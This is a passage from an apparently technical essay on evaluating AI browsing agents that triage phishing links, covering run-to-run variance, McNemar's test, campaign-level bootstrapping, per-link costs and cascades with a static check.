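Each model visited each site once, and Liu and colleagues warn that the intervals don't estimate how much a rerun would change the scores. The intervals are still wide enough to include luck on individual sites, because it adds to the spread between sites. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the combined variation from sites and luck total noise. For GPT-5.6 SOL, which scored 62.8%, total noise is about 4 percentage points either way, but one run per site isn't enough to tell how much of that is luck. The intervals would miss anything that affected a whole run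 at once, such as a provider's update to the model.

The missing information matters most for failed runs. GPT-5.6 SOL failed during execution on 120 sites, or 20% of the total. One retry would cut that to about 4% if the failures were random, but would not help if the same sites failed every time. Chance may play a large part. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers four tasks such as estimating redshifts, 42% of agent configurations finished some runs but not others.

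Chen and colleagues repeated MemoPhishAgent's ablation tests five times. The full agent's recall averaged 0.914, with a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.035. The published standard deviations are also inconsistent with each other. Given the share of phishing links in SocPhish, the reported variation in recall and precision implies a standard deviation in accuracy of at most about 0.007, but the paper reports 0.018.

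The largest study of variation between repeated runs used coding agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 setups ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Within each setup, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) to zero didn't remove the variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation, because that changes the behaviour under test.

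One of those agents solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs, and 15.5% in all five. A triage agent with the same success rates would catch about a third of the phishing sites in an average run, but it would miss more than half of those in at least one of the other four runs.

A single run can produce a large lead by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that led another by 0.054 in a single run. After repeated runs, the lead was 0.0035, with an interval that included zero.

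In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and the researchers estimate that reliable comparisons of the agents would need 39 to 113 runs each. A triage score varies less between runs because it averages over hundreds of sites, but their warning about small numbers of runs applies fully to a claim about one site, such as that an agent can pass a particular gate.

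### Replaying each trace several times

Replay can separate variation in judgement from variation in collection. The evaluator sends the agent to a site several times, stores each trace, and gives each trace to the adjudicator several times. These invented results are for the fake voicemail page:

| Replays that ended in "phishing" | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
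| Agent B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The two agents have similar averages, 75% and 70%, but different faults. Agent A's adjudicator is consistent, so the error on the third visit happened during collection. Agent B's adjudicator is inconsistent on every trace, and a majority vote over several replays would help.

Agent A's third trace may show whether the agent or the site was responsible. If the collector never tapped the prompt, the agent missed it, but if the tap returned an error, the site may have changed or blocked the collector. Repeated visits to a local site that resets between runs are a cleaner test, because any remaining variation must come from the agent or its software.

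With n sites, v visits to each and r replays of each trace, the variance of the average score is

S/n + V/(nv) + J/(nvr),

where S is the variance between sites, V the variance between visits to the same site, and J the variance between replays of the same trace. Extra replays shrink only the last term, extra visits shrink the last two, and extra sites shrink all three.

A fixed number of runs is best spread over as many sites as possible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 runs. If the variance between items is five times the variance between runs, running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 items 40 times each.

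Sites also need labels, though, and labelling often costs more than another run. If three annotators spend two minutes each on a site at $40 an hour, its label costs $4.00, compared with about $0.24 for a TraceScope run. The best number of runs per site is then

√[(cost of a label / cost of a run) × (variance between runs / variance between sites)].

Mustahsan and colleagues ran search agents and other models up to 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. Differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance. The formula's recommended number of runs per site is six at a 30% share and two at 77%.

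The evaluator should average the runs for each site before calculating a standard error. Runs on the same site are not independent, so treating five runs on each of 100 sites as 500 independent results makes the confidence interval too narrow. Miller warns against this mistake, which appears in one of Mustahsan and colleagues' formulas.

### Sites where only one system is right

When two systems judge the same sites, the sites on which both are right, or both wrong, don't help to tell them apart. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. In this invented example, an agent and a static baseline have each judged 155 phishing sites:

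| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 85 | 23 |
| Agent wrong | 8 | 39 |

The test statistic is (23 − 8) / √(23 + 8) = 2.7. This is above 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so two equally good systems would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

The number of sites to collect depends on D, the share on which the evaluator expects the systems to disagree, and d, the expected difference in recall:

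n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d².

If only the agent is right on 15% of phishing sites and only the baseline is right on 5%, D is 0.20 and d is 0.10. The formula gives 155 phishing sites for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Mustahsan and colleagues use a more cautious version of the test, which would need about 175. If each system instead judged a separate sample, with recalls of 70% and 60% as in the table, each would need about 356 phishing sites.

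If 10% of the links in an unselected queue lead to phishing sites, the evaluator needs about 1,550 links to get 155 phishing sites. Harmless sites need a separate calculation, because differences in false alarms are usually smaller. If 3% of harmless sites trigger a false alarm from only the first system and 1% from only the second, the evaluator needs about 780 harmless sites to detect this difference.

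Pairing results by problem and averaging over many runs makes smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison. Doing both reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

By these standards, TraceScope's overall lead in its main test is statistically significant. It found 127 more phishing sites than PhishVLM, and even if the two disagreed as often as their totals allow, McNemar's test statistic would be above 8. The test doesn't show what caused the lead, and there are too few gated sites to help explain it. TraceScope caught 2 of the 12 gated sites, so the 95% interval for its detection rate is roughly 5% to 45%. McNemar's test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements, and TraceScope and PhishVLM disagreed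 on at most three of those sites.

Comparing many systems also increases the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. The ten models in RiskChainBench form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear different at the 5% significance level. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing models, corrects for this and calculates sample sizes.

### Resampling whole campaigns

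All these calculations treat sites as independent, which copies from one phishing kit aren't.

The evaluator can account for this by bootstrapping campaigns instead of sites. Suppose the 155 phishing sites belong to 31 campaigns. The evaluator draws 31 campaigns at random, allowing repeats, and includes every site in each one, with both systems' verdicts from every run. They then calculate the difference in recall between the systems and repeat the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the differences.

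If every campaign has m sites, and ρ is the correlation between results within a campaign, the variance is larger than for independent sites by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five sites per campaign and a correlation of 0.5 between sites in the same campaign, the required sample size triples. The 155 sites then provide as much information as about 52 independent ones, so the evaluator needs about 465. Adding sites from new campaigns helps more than adding sites from campaigns already in the sample, which provides almost no new information when the correlation is high.

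The correction can be large. Miller calculated it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled.

Liu and colleagues resampled individual sites in RiskChainBench, although some belong to the same family of hosts, which isn't necessarily a campaign. Because no family has more than eight sites, the standard errors would be at most about 2.1 times too small even if sites in the same family always gave identical results. The actual understatement is probably much smaller.

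### What $0.24 per link buys

Zhang and colleagues report that TraceScope's model fees were a median of $0.24 per link, compared with $1.33 for two minutes of an analyst's time, a 5.5-fold saving. The most expensive 1% of links cost $1.73 or more each, which they compare with at least ten minutes of manual work. Costs rose when the agent met repeated challenges or obscured code.

A budget depends on the mean cost, which the paper doesn't give. The published median and 99th percentile are compatible with a mean from $0.24 to nearly $1. At the top of that range, the saving compared with two minutes of an analyst's time would be about a quarter.

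The comparison also assumes that the agent replaces the analyst entirely. The table below shows what happens if it doesn't. It covers 1,000 links, 100 of them phishing, and assumes a mean cost of $0.24 and the error rates from TraceScope's main test. At those rates, the agent would raise 101 alarms.

| | Model fees | Analysts' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, two minutes on every link | $0 | $1,333 | $1,333 |
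| Agent, two minutes on each alarm only | $240 | $135 | $375 |
| Agent, one minute on every report | $240 | $667 | $907 |
| Agent, two minutes on every report | $240 | $1,333 | $1,573 |

If analysts read every report, the agent has to save them at least 22 seconds per link to cover its fees. Bono's randomised trial at Microsoft suggests that it may not save that much. Analysts without the agent took about 57 minutes to review 25 emails, or 2.3 minutes each, which supports Zhang and colleagues' two-minute assumption. (The paper's table gives the times in seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.) Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and still reviewed every email took about 50 minutes, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the trial's productivity gain came from analysts skipping emails that the agent had cleared.

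Skipping those emails saves money only if the agent rarely clears a malicious one. At the $100 per miss used in the earlier cost example, the 22 phishing sites that TraceScope would miss cost $2,200, nine times its fees. Having analysts review the cleared links might not recover all of that. When Bono gave some analysts a false "not malicious" verdict on malicious emails, they missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent.

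Analysts working without the agent also make mistakes. They found 79% of the malicious emails, and only 42% of their alarms were correct. A fair comparison would give the same links to the agent and to analysts working without it, and count the errors of each.

Fees also depend on the whole system, not just its model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same coding job on the same model would cost $0.08 through one agent and $1.86 through another. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the provider had stored from earlier requests and could process at a discount.

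For a team that already has a detector, the most useful figure is the cost of each additional malicious site found:

extra cost per link / (prevalence × gain in recall).

TraceScope's recall was 0.52 higher than PhishVLM's. If PhishVLM's running cost is negligible, each extra phishing site TraceScope caught cost about $1.34 in fees in the main test, where 34% of links were phishing. That would rise to $4.57 if 10% of links were phishing and $46 if 1% were. These costs are for the whole system, not browsing alone. If TraceScope's model could close half the recall gap from a snapshot, the cost of each site found by browsing would roughly double.

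### Sending only uncertain links to the agent

In a cascade, a cheap static check classifies the easy links and leaves the rest to the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as one of TraceScope's intended uses, but in their tests they sent it every link.

The static stage can cost very little. *CLASP* (2025) uses several language-model agents to examine a page's address, HTML and screenshot. It cost $3.18 per 1,000 sites and took 2.8 seconds per site. The number of links passed on to the browsing agent depends heavily on the model. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), a Qwen model flagged 65.2% of phishing sites, cleared 5.2% and gave an uncertain verdict on 29.6%. Another model, Janus, gave an uncertain verdict on 73%.

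The recall of a cascade is

share flagged by the static check + share left uncertain × agent's recall on the uncertain sites.

With Qwen as the static check, even a perfect agent couldn't raise recall above 94.8%, because it would never see the phishing sites that Qwen had cleared. The agent's recall on the uncertain sites may also be well below its overall recall, since those sites are probably harder.

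The next example again has 1,000 links, 100 of them phishing. It combines Qwen's rates on phishing sites with *CLASP*'s price. The other figures for the static check and cascade are invented. The static check wrongly flags 18 harmless links and leaves 270 undecided. The agent then finds half of the 30 undecided phishing sites and wrongly flags 14 harmless ones. The last row uses TraceScope's published rates.

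| | Phishing found | Harmless flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static check, uncertain links cleared | 65 | 18 | $3 |
| Static check, then agent | 80 | 32 | $75 |
| Static check, then analysts who make no mistakes | 95 | 18 | $403 |
| Agent on every link | 78 | 23 | $240 |

Adding the agent to the static check costs $4.80 for each extra phishing site found. Using analysts instead of the agent would find another 15 sites for $328 more, or about $22 each, which is worthwhile if a miss costs $100. An evaluation of a cascade therefore needs to compare it with analysts reviewing the same uncertain links, as well as with the agent alone.

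The cascade's estimated cost may be too low, because the links that a static check can't classify are likely to be the ones with long challenges and obfuscated code. If running the agent costs $0.60 for each of those links and $0.24 for each of the others, the cascade would save about 47% of the cost of running the agent on every link, not the 69% in the table.

To evaluate a cascade, the evaluator runs both the static check and the agent on every test link, including links the static check decides with confidence. The evaluator can then use the stored verdicts to calculate recall, false alarms and cost for any uncertainty threshold without further visits, and to count how many of the static check's misses the agent would have caught. The evaluator should choose the threshold using sites outside the test set. The agent's visits should also be delayed by as long as the real queue would delay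 them, because many phishing sites will have disappeared by then.
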